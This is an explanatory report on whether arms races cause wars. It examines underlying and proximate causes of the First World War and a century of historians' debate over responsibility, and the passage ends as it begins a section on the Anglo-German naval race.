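# Do arms races cause wars? Underlying and proximate causes, from 1914 to the AI race

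## The road to 1914 and the vocabulary of causes

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rivals build up their forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. In the best-known case, the great powers of Europe competed in battleships, artillery and trained soldiers for about a decade before the First World War began in the summer of 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had feared that the spending would end in catastrophe, and after nearly 40 million casualties many people took it as proven that the arms had caused the war. Historians and political scientists have argued about it ever since. The same question now applies to the competition between companies and states to build advanced artificial intelligence. The answer in either case depends on what one means by a cause, which the events of 1914 help to clarify.

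### From two alliances to a general war

At the start of the twentieth century, two alliances faced each other on the continent. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had formed the Triple Alliance between 1879 and 1882, and France and Russia had been allies since 1894. Britain belonged to neither. The historian Eric Dorn Brose, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, judges that the two blocs were roughly equal in strength in 1904 and that neither had reason to expect an attack. Britain made this balance uncertain because its navy would have given whichever side it joined an overwhelming advantage at sea.

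Over the next three years Britain moved closer to France and Russia. It settled its colonial differences with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and the three became the Triple Entente, an understanding rather than a formal alliance. In February 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed that it made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany began building ships of the same type. Talks on slowing the naval race ended in 1912 because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in any continental war and Britain would not give one. Most armies changed little in size until about 1912, although their spending on new weapons had been rising for years. Then Germany, France and Austria-Hungary all expanded their armies quickly, and in June 1914 Russia adopted an expansion programme that would run until 1917.

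A series of crises accompanied the build-up. In 1905 Germany, hoping to split Britain from France, demanded rights of its own in Morocco, which Britain had just recognised as a French sphere of influence. Germany gained nothing, and the British and French armies began planning together. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, a province that Serbia wanted. Serbia turned to Russia for help, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and Russia, still weak after losing a war to Japan, gave way in 1909. In the summer of 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco, which caused another war scare. In October 1912 four small Balkan states attacked the Ottoman Empire and pushed it back, and in 1913 they fought among themselves over the conquered land. The great powers stayed out of both Balkan wars.

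The political scientist Joseph Nye (2014), in *Inevitability and War*, finds that the crises bred complacency because they had all proved manageable, and frustration because each compromise left people asking why the other side had not given up more. Some people at the time saw the crises as practice in keeping the peace. Kaiser Wilhelm II, under attack from German nationalists after the second Moroccan crisis, swore he would not "chicken out" again.

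On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Historians call the next five weeks of diplomatic and military decisions the July crisis. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum and declared war on it on 28 July. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, which meant calling up reserves and moving the army to its wartime positions. Germany also mobilised, and declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August. Italy stayed neutral at first. The Ottoman Empire joined the war on Germany's side at the end of October.

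### Underlying causes, proximate causes and triggers

Any account of these events has to distinguish causes that were decades old from those that were only hours old. An underlying cause is a long-standing condition that makes an outcome possible or more likely, such as a rivalry or an arms race. A proximate cause is an event or decision that brings about the outcome soon afterwards, such as an order to mobilise. The trigger is the proximate cause that starts the final sequence of events, and in 1914 that was the assassination.

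Nye divides the causes of war into deep, intermediate and precipitating ones, and compares them to the logs, kindling and match of a fire. Logs can lie for years without burning, and if it rains before someone brings a match, they may not catch fire. A strong underlying cause therefore makes war probable but not certain.

Historians also divide causes in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the division into underlying and proximate causes. John Keiger, in *Thinking the Causes of World War I*, contrasts structural explanations, which rest on impersonal forces such as nationalism or the alliance system, with intentional ones, which rest on what particular people decided. The two divisions overlap, but an intentional decision can produce an underlying cause. A few German leaders decided in the late 1890s to build a large battle fleet, and by 1914 the results of that decision were an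 underlying cause because they had become part of the existing situation.

### Thucydides and the truest explanation

Writers have looked for the causes of war behind the immediate quarrel since ancient times. Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BC after a string of disputes. Athens had allied itself with Corcyra, an enemy of Sparta's ally Corinth, given the city of Potidaea an ultimatum and cut off Megara's trade. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides sets out these complaints at length so that nobody need ever ask how the war began. But he thought the truest explanation, though the one least often put forward, was "the growth of the Athenians to greatness, which brought fear to the Lacedaemonians", or Spartans (C. F. Smith's 1919 translation).

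Thucydides' distinction differs somewhat from the modern one between underlying and proximate causes. He contrasts what the two sides said in public with what they mostly left unsaid, and he does not dismiss the public complaints as pretexts, since he writes that they led the parties to break their truce. His truest explanation also combines a distant cause with an immediate one. Athenian power had grown over decades, while Sparta's fear of it directly influenced the decision to fight. Thucydides mentions that fear again when he describes the vote, reporting that the Spartans chose war less because their allies had persuaded them than because they feared Athens.

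How inevitable the war seems in Thucydides depends partly on the translator. In Smith's translation, fear forces the Spartans to war. In Richard Crawley's, Athenian growth and Spartan alarm "made war inevitable", which is a larger claim, because people who feel forced into a war have still decided to fight it. Crawley also writes of an "immediate cause" where Smith writes only of a cause, so the neat contrast between immediate and real causes comes partly from Crawley's translation.

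Thucydides may also have been wrong. According to Nye, the historian Donald Kagan argues that Athenian power was no longer growing before 431 BC, and that the Spartans feared a slave revolt even more than they feared Athens. In Kagan's view, the war came from a series of misjudgements, in which Corinth expected Athens to back down and the Athenian leader Pericles overreacted. A claim about an underlying cause therefore has to show that the condition existed and that it influenced the people who made the decision.

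In a 1984 essay, the British historian Michael Howard applied Thucydides' formula to 1914 almost unchanged, arguing that Germany feared the growth of Russian power and Britain feared German domination of the continent. He concluded that arms races do not in themselves cause wars, because they are only a means by which states try to match one another's power, much as royal marriages once were. He may well be right about motives, but arms races could still help cause wars, because a fleet that one government builds to keep up gives its rival more hostile power to fear.

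### Taylor's road accidents

In *Origins of the Second World War* (1961), A. J. P. Taylor made a comparison that historians of both world wars still argue with. "Wars are much like road accidents," he wrote, because each has a general cause as well as particular ones. Without the internal combustion engine and people's wish to travel, there would be no road accidents at all. Yet no sensible motorist on trial for dangerous driving would blame the crash on the existence of cars. The police and the courts look for particular causes, such as the driver's error, speed, drink, the brakes or the road surface.

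Taylor's counterpart to the engine was "international anarchy", the absence of any authority above sovereign states, which he argued made war possible but not certain. He thought that writers who had explained the First World War by its profound causes were often correct, but that they had drawn attention away from why the war happened when it did. He concluded that the two enquiries complement each other, though readers sometimes take the passage as an attack on profound causes altogether.

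He was harsher about general causes that never vary. Every great state in 1914 was capitalist, so one could blame capitalism for the war, but by the same reasoning it had caused the previous generation of peace. A condition present in both war and peace cannot explain the change from one to the other. The arms race does better on this test than capitalism or anarchy, because the pace of arming varied a good deal between 1904 and 1914. The race is more like the growth of traffic on a particular road than the invention of the engine, and one can at least ask whether accidents became more frequent as the traffic grew.

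Taylor's list of particular causes is also odd because it includes faulty brakes and a bad road surface, which are standing conditions. They existed before the driver set out, and on another day the car might have come home safely despite them.

### Why the labels shift

The oddity arises because "underlying" and "proximate" are relative terms, like "near" and "far". The enlargement of the French and German armies just before the war is an underlying cause relative to the shots at Sarajevo, since it was already in place when the assassin fired. But it is a proximate cause relative to the quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, the provinces that France had lost to Germany in 1871, since the decisions to enlarge the armies came long after that quarrel began and shortly before the war.

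Careful writers therefore place the arms race at different depths in the chain of causes. Brose treats deep-rooted rivalries and security fears as the underlying cause and the arms race as their result. Keiger reports that some historians count the arms race itself as an underlying or structural cause. Nye ranks German policy as an intermediate cause and counts starting a naval race among its blunders. The three could agree about every event and still classify the arms race differently. From here on, this report classifies causes relative to the outbreak of general war in August 1914, so the arms race counts as an underlying cause unless another reference point is stated.

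Causes differ in how distant they are in time, but people also disagree about which of many necessary conditions deserves to be called the cause. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, the philosopher W. H. Dray (1986) discusses the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré's answer that we pick out whatever departs from the normal course of things and give special weight to voluntary actions. In one of their examples, a famine follows a drought. A local peasant blames the drought, since the crops are adequate in a year of ordinary rain. Officials of a world food authority know that droughts recur, so they blame the government for keeping no reserves. The peasant and the officials accept the same facts but have different ideas of what is normal.

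Dray found the same pattern in the dispute over Taylor's book. Taylor compared Hitler's foreign policy with several centuries of great-power behaviour, thought it normal, and attributed the war to the failures of the other powers. His critic Hugh Trevor-Roper judged it by the standards of the years after 1918 and thought it abnormal. The arms race before 1914 can be analysed in the same way. Someone who regards heavy arming as normal for Europe will see the assassination as the cause, while someone who starts from the earlier crises, which passed without a general war, will ask what had changed by 1914, and the arming will stand out.

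Keiger quotes the French historian Marc Bloch, who warned that when we select among causes "it is always a choice". But whether the war would have come without the arms race is a question of fact, and the answer, though hard to find, does not depend on the standpoint we choose.

### Four questions in one

The question "What caused the war?" combines at least four questions: why a war happened at all, why it happened when it did, why it spread to so many states, and who was responsible. This division is a working tool for this report and does not come from the literature. Later sections use it because an arms race can be a good answer to one of these questions and a poor answer to another.

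The war that began on 28 July was between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and its outbreak can be explained with hardly a mention of battleships. According to Nye, Austria-Hungary wanted to weaken Serbia before it became a magnet for the Slavs inside the empire. The Austrian chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, said outright that this, not vengeance for the archduke, was the reason for fighting.

Keiger points out that a long list of structural causes can make the war look inevitable without explaining why it came in 1914 rather than earlier or later. The arms build-up helps explain the timing better than causes such as nationalism do, because military programmes have completion dates. General staffs could work out when a rival would be stronger, and some German leaders preferred to fight before then.

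Keiger notes that twenty-three international wars took place on the European continent between 1815 and 1914, about half of them small, and that none set all the great powers fighting one another. The alliances are part of the reason why Austria's war on Serbia did. Brose argues that the naval race also contributed, because fear of German sea power helped bring Britain in and the seizure of two battleships helped bring in the Ottoman Empire. British yards had just finished the ships for the Ottoman navy when the Admiralty seized them in early August, days before their crews were to sail. Cemal Pasha, one of the three men who dominated the Ottoman government, demanded the money back and then the ships. Germany offered compensation and let the Ottoman navy have the battle cruiser *Goeben*, which in late October led the bombardment of Russia's Black Sea coast that brought the empire into the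 war. The seizure doesn't fully explain the Ottoman entry, since the Ottomans had already negotiated an alliance with Germany in July. But that alliance was meant mainly to protect them against Russia, and most of the Young Turks, the party in power, had no wish to fight the whole Entente.

Responsibility does not follow automatically from causation. Dray discusses Hart and Honoré's case of a person in New York who carelessly starts a fire that burns down a neighbour's house and then a whole row. The law there held that person liable only for the first house. Showing that someone caused a harm gives a reason to hold them responsible, but other considerations may outweigh it. Responsibility for an arms race is hard to assign because each side can say that it was only responding to the other. But unlike Taylor's motorist, who did not invent the engine, several of the governments that declared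 war in 1914 had ordered the ships and enlarged the armies themselves.

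## How historians' explanations changed after 1914

The governments that went to war in 1914 were already arguing, before the fighting began, about who had caused it, because each needed its citizens to believe that the enemy had attacked. Raymond Poincaré, the French president, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that no stray clash could make France look like the aggressor. German leaders used the Russian mobilisation of 30 July to win socialists' and trade unionists' support for a war of defence. Foreign ministries then hurriedly published selections from their own papers, as the historian William Mulligan describes in 1914-1918-online. Historians have had to work with evidence from interested parties ever since.

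In the century after 1914, historians alternated between attributing the war mainly to the decisions of particular governments and attributing it mainly to conditions that all the governments shared. Views of the arms race also changed. Sir Edward Grey treated it as the main cause, most historians of the 1920s treated it as one condition among several, and Fritz Fischer in the 1960s treated it as part of Germany's preparation for a war it already wanted.

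### Imperialism, secret diplomacy and Article 231

Few writers could see confidential documents during the war, so many explained it by national character. The German economist Werner Sombart described a clash between the British "merchant" and the German "hero". Critics of the war looked for causes the warring states shared. In Britain, E. D. Morel and the Union of Democratic Control blamed secret diplomacy and demanded that parliament control foreign policy. Socialists who met at Zimmerwald in Switzerland in September 1915 set aside the question of immediate responsibility and blamed imperialism, by which they meant each nation's capitalists trying to profit from the world's labour and natural resources.

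Vladimir Lenin took the same view, drawing partly on the British writer J. A. Hobson. Mulligan points out that it suited a revolutionary because it both contradicted the socialists who supported the war as national defence and made the suffering of millions an argument for overthrowing the system. Taylor's objection to every explanation based on capitalism applies here too, since the same empires had competed for decades without a general war. Lenin's view did help historians, because the Bolsheviks had no wish to defend the Tsar's foreign policy and, once in power, published documents that incriminated it.

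The peace settlement linked blame for the war to payment for it. In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919), Germany accepted "the responsibility of Germany and her allies for causing all the loss and damage" that the Allies had suffered in a war imposed on them by the aggression of Germany and its allies. The article opens the part of the treaty on reparations and does not contain the word "guilt". The American delegation, with the future secretary of state John Foster Dulles in a central role, inserted it to base the claim for payment on legal liability rather than the right of the victor. According to the encyclopedia entry *Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles*, Dulles and his colleague Norman Davis sought a compromise with the British and French in which Germany would be morally responsible for the whole cost of the war but pay only for damage to civilians, because it could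 not afford more. In Article 232, which American Foreign Relations' *Reparations* (1919) prints alongside Article 231, the Allies concede that Germany cannot pay in full.

The German foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, denounced Article 231 as the "war guilt clause", which turned a statement of legal liability into an insult to national honour. According to *The Official Responsibility*, in the document collection GHDI, the article became a rallying cry for the German right. Disproving the article's historical claim would now weaken the case for reparations, so the German Foreign Office set up a special section to attack it and paid for journals and lecture tours, particularly in the United States. The German government had been nervous about the evidence from the start. After the Kaiser's abdication, it let Karl Kautsky, a socialist who had gone to prison for opposing the war,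 work on the Foreign Office papers from July 1914, and then appointed two other men to moderate his work. Mombauer, in *Scholars in Arms*, writes that many historians who published on the subject after the war were in the pay of governments or wanted to continue the war on paper.

### Grey and Fay on the condition of Europe

People usually cite Grey for the claim that the growth of armaments made war inevitable. He makes a more careful claim in the last chapter of his memoir, *Twenty-Five Years* (1925), where he sets out his reasoning most fully. Even if Prussian militarism was guilty of starting the war in 1914, as Grey believed, one would still have to ask whether peace could have lasted much longer in a Europe where every country felt driven to defend itself and some neighbour interpreted every defensive measure as preparation for an attack. He argued that all the governments had armed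 for security and had become more afraid each year. Even the Germans, who thought their army invincible, were beginning to worry about what would happen in a few years, when their neighbours had finished arming. Grey concluded that fear "predisposes to violence and catastrophe".

Political scientists now call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. A predisposition is weaker than inevitability, and it fits the definition of an underlying cause well. Grey's evidence was mostly what he had seen in office, and he had a personal interest in the argument because it draws attention away from his own diplomacy in July 1914. Yet he thought Germany was more responsible than anyone else for the condition of Europe, because it had forced the pace in armaments. He wanted the victors to learn from this, and warned that if they relied on exclusive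 alliances and armaments of their own, Germany and Russia would eventually combine against them.

The American historian Sidney Bradshaw Fay divided *The Origins of the World War* (1928) into two volumes: "Before Sarajevo", on underlying causes, and "After Sarajevo", on immediate causes, which this report calls proximate causes. He named five underlying causes: secret alliances, militarism, nationalism, economic imperialism and the newspaper press. He thought the alliances were the most important. They had helped to keep the peace, because allies often restrained each other for fear of being dragged into a war, but they also ensured that if war did come, it would involve all the great powers. Germany backed Austria-Hungary in the Balkans because it needed to keep its one dependable ally, and France backed Russia there although it had no direct political interest in the region. In Fay's account,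 armies and navies grew because the alliances had divided Europe into two groups that were suspicious of each other.

Fay's argument explains better why the war spread than why it began. To explain its outbreak, he turned to the immediate causes. He held Austria-Hungary more responsible than any other power for the war's immediate origin, because its foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, wrote the ultimatum to Serbia in the hope that Serbia would reject it. Fay concluded that Germany had not plotted a European war and had tried, too late, to restrain its ally, and that Russia's general mobilisation made the war unavoidable. He thought Grey could probably have prevented it by warning early, either telling Germany that Britain would fight or telling France and Russia that it would not, although he accepted that a divided cabinet made the warning to Germany impossible. He rejected the verdict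 of Versailles because the victors had based it on incomplete and sometimes unsound evidence.

People who list his five causes often leave out two of his qualifications. He warned that a country's share of responsibility for the July crisis might differ from its share for the dangerous situation that came before. He also doubted that the alliances, the armaments and the rest would have led to war without the assassination, which raises the question of whether another trigger would also have started one.

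Other historians soon disagreed with Fay. Harry Elmer Barnes went further and blamed mainly Serbia, France and Russia. Bernadotte Schmitt blamed Germany, and later admitted it had always troubled him that he and Fay had reached such different conclusions from the same documents. In public debate, however, the idea that nobody had wanted the war became popular. By 1933 David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, was writing that the nations had "slithered over the brink" into war.

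### What the published documents covered

In a passage that the blogger Conrad (2013) quotes, Fay recalled that wartime writers had blamed a few individuals, chiefly the Kaiser and the German and Austrian militarists. He said the approach changed once fuller documents began to appear in 1919. But governments chose which documents to publish, and their choices influenced which causes historians found.

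The largest collection was *Die Grosse Politik*, more than forty volumes that the German Foreign Office published in the 1920s. The editors left out some of the Kaiser's revealing marginal notes and falsified other documents. They also began the series in the 1870s, just after the Franco-Prussian War. In 1926 the French ambassador in Berlin warned that France would lose the contest for world opinion if it did not publish its own papers, and the French collection that followed began at the same point. A historian who works through forty such volumes reads about four decades of rivalry before reaching the archduke's murder, so the July crisis is likely to seem like the last episode of a long decline. This was convenient for Germany, because a historian who begins in July 1914 has to deal almost at once with the "blank cheque", Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even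 at the risk of war with Russia.

Because of the starting date, we can learn little about how important the old causes were from the amount of evidence for them. The long-run explanations can still be true, since the alliances, for example, did form in those decades.

The documents also came almost entirely from foreign ministries. Historians could seldom see the records of war ministries, general staffs, banks and arms manufacturers. Mulligan argues that historians therefore tended to assume that diplomats had made the key decisions, and underestimated the part that soldiers and business played. Governments ordered battleships and enlarged armies largely through departments other than the foreign ministry, so historians in the 1920s had far better evidence about alliances than about armaments. This may partly explain why Fay ranked the alliances first.

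But having several national collections also helped historians, who could compare different diplomats' accounts of the same conversation. Even so, Harold Temperley, who worked on the British series, admitted, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth."

### Renouvin and Albertini on the decisions of 1914

Some of the best interwar historians used these documents to argue that decisions mattered more than conditions. Pierre Renouvin, a French historian who had lost an arm in the war, wrote that historians should explain events rather than assign responsibility. He nevertheless held German and Austro-Hungarian leaders primarily responsible because they had been willing to risk a general war, which German leaders had believed was bound to come. He thought this mattered more than Russia's mobilisation.

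Renouvin's evidence did not fully support his verdict. In the London Review of Books, the historian Christopher Clark discusses Perry Anderson's *Disputing Disaster* (2024), a study of six historians of the war's origins. Anderson finds that Renouvin's narrative shows interlocking decisions in several capitals, while his conclusion holds Germany and Austria-Hungary solely responsible. Renouvin was close to Poincaré and wrote strikingly little about Poincaré's visit to St Petersburg shortly before the war. He also did not mention that France and Russia had widened the scope of their alliance in 1912. Clark is one of Anderson's six and has long argued for shared responsibility, but the omissions are a matter of record.

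Luigi Albertini, a former editor of the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, used interviews as well as the ministries' papers. His collaborator Luciano Magrini interviewed many of the Serbs and Austrians who had taken part in the crisis. Albertini's three volumes, published in 1942 and 1943, are still the starting point for serious research on July 1914. He found fault with everyone. Berchtold and the German leaders had gambled on a local war, the Russian foreign minister Sergei Sazonov had misunderstood what mobilisation would lead to, and Grey had failed to warn Germany clearly. But Albertini placed the "final, definite responsibility" on the German military planners, because under their plans mobilisation meant war.

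If Albertini is right, an important part of the military explanation has little to do with the number of guns or ships, because dangerous war plans and arms races can each occur without the other. He was less convincing when he claimed that Berlin had decided in advance what part everyone would play. Clark objects that Albertini never made the case for this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the recklessness and error that Albertini described elsewhere.

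### Fischer, Ritter and Wehler on Germany

After 1945 historians in Western Europe mostly preferred to share out the blame. France and West Germany were becoming partners, and a joint commission of their historians, including Renouvin, recommended that school textbooks adopt the interwar explanation. Gerhard Ritter, West Germany's leading conservative historian and another member of the commission, argued that German politicians had given way to military thinking since the late nineteenth century. His main example was the Schlieffen Plan, under which the army would march through Belgium to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had accepted the plan as a military necessity without asking whether it made political sense. But Ritter denied that any German leader, civilian or military, had sought the war.

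Fischer attacked this position in two books, in 1961 and 1969. He argued that Germany had uniquely aggressive aims and that its leaders had planned the war from late 1912. In his account, they were anxious about their deteriorating position at home and abroad, which they had brought on themselves. They had blocked constitutional reform, and their threatening moves over Morocco and the Balkans had frightened the other powers into combining against them. Fischer and his assistants had searched the German archives more thoroughly than anyone before them. In 1965 he declared that no document in the world could weaken the truth that Germany alone had willed war in July 1914.

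Fischer treated the enlargement of the German army from 1912 as preparation for a war that German leaders had decided on. If he was right, that decision was a common cause of the arming and the war, meaning that it produced both and neither caused the other.

Much depends on two pieces of evidence. The first is a meeting on 8 December 1912, later known as the War Council, at which the Kaiser and several generals and admirals discussed whether to go to war at once or wait about eighteen months. The Kaiser did not invite the chancellor or the foreign secretary. John Röhl, the historian who did most to defend Fischer's reading, checked one admiral's original diary and found that the published version differed from it. By the time Mombauer (2014) interviewed him in *Expert opinion*, Röhl had come to believe that the Germans decided on war in November 1912 and lost their nerve in December, after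 their ambassador in London warned that Britain would fight. Clark, in the same programme, replied that nobody had ever shown that those at the meeting planned or postponed a war, and that the admiral had ended his own entry by calling the result zero. He agreed that German leaders were thinking seriously about war, but pointed out that leaders in other capitals were too. Röhl's revised view concedes a good deal, because postponing a war in panic is different from planning one for the summer of 1914.

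The other is the September Programme, a list of war aims that Bethmann Hollweg signed on 9 September 1914. It proposed to secure Germany in west and east "for all imaginable time", in Röhl's translation, and included the break-up of Belgium and an empire across central Africa. Fischer inferred that Germany had gone to war to achieve these aims. Clark objected that "a cause has to be precedent in time", and the war had started in August. A later document can still be evidence of an earlier intention, and Röhl traces some of the demands to the chancellor's handwritten notes. But the earliest of these notes dates from 16 August, about two weeks after Germany declared war, and all the warring states drew up ambitious aims once the fighting had begun. Sean McMeekin, in *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011), makes a similar inference about Russia from a plan of November 1914, which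 was also written after the war began.

Ritter and his ally Egmont Zechlin had raised related objections in the 1960s. They thought the Kaiser's marginal notes could show either that he was planning a war or only that he was impulsive. Ritter also rejected Fischer's method. He assumed that governments make foreign policy in response to other states, not to pressures at home, and he traced German anxiety to the encirclement that Britain's agreement with Russia had completed in 1907. Both sides agreed that German leaders were afraid, but disagreed about whether Germany had created the danger itself. Fischer's opponents also tried to hinder his planned lecture tours of the United States.

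Hans-Ulrich Wehler and other younger historians extended Fischer's argument to domestic politics. Wehler traced the war to the authoritarian features of Germany's 1871 constitution. He argued that landowners, industrialists, army officers and senior officials had allied to keep power from the workers, and that an expansionist foreign policy helped them put off reform at the risk of war. This account explains why Germany pursued a risky policy for several decades, but the constitution was the same in 1904 as in 1914, so it cannot explain on its own why war came in 1914.

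By the late 1970s, German responsibility was the new orthodoxy. Fischer's evidence was the strongest yet, but West German students were also demanding a full reckoning with the Nazi past, and agreeing with Fischer became a sign of good character. Critics have since emphasized that Fischer had belonged to the Nazi Party and lied about his reasons for joining, which has little bearing on whether he was right. His success also changed how historians worked. According to Anderson, they turned from large studies of several powers to books on single countries, because there seemed little point in studying how the powers interacted if responsibility was settled. This was a poor way to study arms races, which are interactions between rivals.

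The strict version of Fischer's thesis has lost support. In the Claremont Review of Books, a reviewer of McMeekin's book judges that a modified version is still the main explanation of why war came when it did. The modified thesis drops the claim that Germany followed a set plan for world domination and puts more weight on German opportunism and fear of a rising Russia. This gives armaments a larger role again, because Germany's fear was partly of the army Russia would have in a few years, and some German leaders thought it better to fight sooner.

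### The improbable war and the centenary

Research after Fischer weakened the explanation that blamed Germany. Samuel Williamson argued that leaders in Vienna wanted a war with Serbia for their own reasons and were not acting at Berlin's direction. Keith Wilson argued that British ministers worried more about Russia's threat to the empire than about Germany. The Cold War then ended without a general war, although two heavily armed blocs had confronted each other for decades. This led historians to ask how the great powers had kept the peace for over forty years before 1914.

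Holger Afflerbach, working on this question with Friedrich Kießling, argued that people before 1914 often spoke of a great war as improbable. His doctoral supervisor, Wolfgang Mommsen, had argued that political and military leaders thought war inevitable. If Afflerbach is right, the general mood was neither the yearly increasing fear that Grey described nor the belief in an inevitable war that Renouvin found among German leaders. The arms race could still have been dangerous, because leaders who think a great war unlikely may take risks that they would otherwise avoid. Afflerbach's question is also biased, because a historian who asks why peace lasted will mostly find things that preserved it, just as those who asked why war came found things that undermined it.

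Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) and Thomas Otte's *July Crisis* (2014), published around the centenary, are the two most comprehensive studies of the crisis since Albertini's. They disagree about individuals. Otte admires Grey and describes the statesmen of Vienna and Berlin, and to a lesser extent St Petersburg, as reckless. Clark thinks Grey put the unity of the Entente ahead of a peaceful settlement, and that the Russian mobilisations did much to escalate the crisis while Germany remained relatively calm militarily. But both books show that many separate decisions led to a war that few of the decision-makers intended, and both conclude that no single country or person deserves most of the blame.

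In his *History Today* review of Anderson's *Disputing Disaster* (2025), Hew Strachan judges that scholarly opinion now leans towards shared responsibility, much as it did in the early 1930s, but that international relations theorists still mostly rely on Fischer. Theorists who use 1914 as a standard example of how wars begin may therefore be using an account that many historians have abandoned. Anderson gives priority to long-run causes, above all the breakdown of the system by which the great powers had managed their disputes since 1815, and the imperial expansion after 1885. Mombauer wrote in 2002 that historians had largely agreed on Germany's primary responsibility. The revised edition of her book, *The Causes of the First World War* (2024), is subtitled "The Long Blame Game", and the publisher describes the question as still contested.

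### Asking how before asking why

At the start of *The Sleepwalkers*, Clark chooses to ask how the war came about before asking why, so that the answers to why can grow out of the answers to how. *Towards a New Consensus?* (Fata, 2022) quotes his explanation that he wants to identify the decisions that brought war, and the reasoning or emotions behind them, without having to "draw up a charge sheet". A historian who starts with why tends to pick a culprit, such as Germany or imperialism, and then collect evidence against it. Starting with how requires the historian to follow all the capitals at once, which makes it more likely that they will notice when a decision in one was a response to a rumour from another.

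The method is less neutral than it sounds, because a narrative has to begin somewhere. Anderson, in *Pathbreakers High and Low*, admires Clark's book, particularly its long first chapter on Serbia, which starts with the overthrow of the ruling dynasty in 1903 and continues to the network that armed the archduke's killers. A reader who begins there will see July 1914 differently from one who begins with the German naval programme. *Die Grosse Politik* had used the same effect on a larger scale. A narrative alone also cannot establish how much a background condition contributed. Clark mentions arms races as one source of distrust among the powers, but a chronological account does not show whether there would have been much less distrust without them.

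Critics have mostly objected to what the new accounts imply about blame. In a review that All in One Boat (2014) reposted, the military historian Gary Sheffield objects that portraying Europe as sleepwalking into war makes the responsibility of individuals and states relative, when the key players knew very well where they were going. He also faults Clark for hurrying through the last week of July and saying too little about military planning and preparedness. Röhl complained that the new accounts made an attempt to dominate Europe look like an accident.

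The objection works better against the title than against the book. Clark judges Poincaré, Grey and the Russian leadership severely. He told Mombauer that it would be crazy to depict the Germans as innocent lambs, and that their promise of support and the pressure they put on Vienna had helped to escalate the crisis. His decision-makers are alert, though each sees only part of what is going on. A better complaint is that Clark is selective about whom he judges. His approach does not determine who is criticised, however, since Otte shares much of it and judges Vienna and Berlin severely.

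### Whether conditions excuse the people who decided

Explanations that blame alliances or arms races may have become popular because they excused everyone. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Fata quotes, argues that this happened between the wars because Germany would never accept a peace based on its own guilt. The easiest solution, he says, was to blame impersonal forces such as the alliance system and the arms race, on whose "uncomplaining shoulders the burden of guilt could be safely placed." Fata adds that if structural forces compelled all the leaders of 1914, then all were equally responsible and none really was. Grey's attempts at mediation would then count the same as the German general staff's pressure for war.

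Trachtenberg is probably right about the motive, but people can have a bad motive for believing something true. Fata's conclusion also depends on the word "compelled". An arms race can make war more likely without forcing anyone to declare it. The historian Holger Herwig takes this middle position. He thinks that militarism, alliances, nationalism and other forces helped to shape the assumptions of the men of 1914, but that those men were responsible for the choices they then made. Fata reports that historians of the pre-war military build-up now insist that the arms race did not precipitate the war. Their view rules out the arms race as a proximate cause, but it could still have been an underlying one.

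Berchtold's ultimatum shows how underlying and proximate causes can both contribute to a war. According to Fay, Austrian leaders knew that Russia was growing stronger every year and thought it might not yet be ready to intervene, so they expected attacking Serbia in 1914 to be less risky than waiting. Russian armament made an early war more attractive, but Berchtold still chose to write an ultimatum that he hoped Serbia would reject, and he was culpable for that choice. If Russia's armaments had been weaker, he might have waited, and a more cautious minister might have waited anyway. Berchtold can be blamed without denying the influence of the Russian programme, just as Taylor's court would convict a motorist for driving too fast on a bad road even if the same speed would have been safe on a good one.

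Conditions can still affect how much blame someone deserves. A leader who acts out of reasonable fear has a better defence than one who acts out of ambition, which is partly why Ritter and Fischer argued so hard over whether Germany had encircled itself. Otte accepts that historians should be fair to the people they study, but he calls it "a form of intellectual surrender" to think that understanding everything means forgiving everything. A government that helped create the general fear by arming itself, as Grey thought Germany had, can hardly use that fear as a full excuse.

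## The Anglo-German naval race

Grey thought Germany had driven the arms buildup, and at sea the record largely supports him. Britain had the world's largest navy and relied on it for food, trade and protection from invasion. Germany had a powerful army and, in the 1890s, only a modest navy. In 1897 Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office, and over the next fifteen years Tirpitz persuaded the Reichstag, the German parliament, to fund a battle fleet second only to Britain's. People who say an arms race caused the First World War usually mean this one.

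### Two-thirds of the Royal Navy

Tirpitz wanted two capital ships for every three British ones. A capital ship was a battleship or, from 1908, a battle cruiser, which was faster and less armoured but had similar guns. He reasoned that Britain would need one and a half times as many ships as Germany to be sure of winning if it attacked in the North Sea. In an example given by the naval historian Matthew Seligmann, a German fleet of 60 battleships would require at least 90 British ones, and Tirpitz believed that Britain could neither afford nor crew that many. He thought Britain might still beat a fleet of 60, but would lose so many ships that France or Russia could then threaten it. A sensible British government would therefore avoid the risk by giving Germany some of what it wanted overseas. The historian Dirk Bönker describes the fleet, in his 1914-1918-online entry on the race, as both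 a deterrent and a lever with which Tirpitz hoped to make Britain accept Germany as an equal.

The plan would work only if Britain behaved as Tirpitz expected for about twenty years. Britain had to stay on bad terms with France and Russia, since otherwise its losses in a battle with Germany would matter much less. It had to leave the German fleet alone while that fleet was still weak. Many Germans doubted that it would, because they remembered the Royal Navy's attack on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen during the Napoleonic Wars and feared a similar surprise attack on their own. Britain also had to compete in the number of its ships rather than their quality. In a war, it had to send its fleet towards the German coast, although it could instead blockade Germany from a distance by closing the exits from the North Sea.

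### The navy laws and the reasons for them

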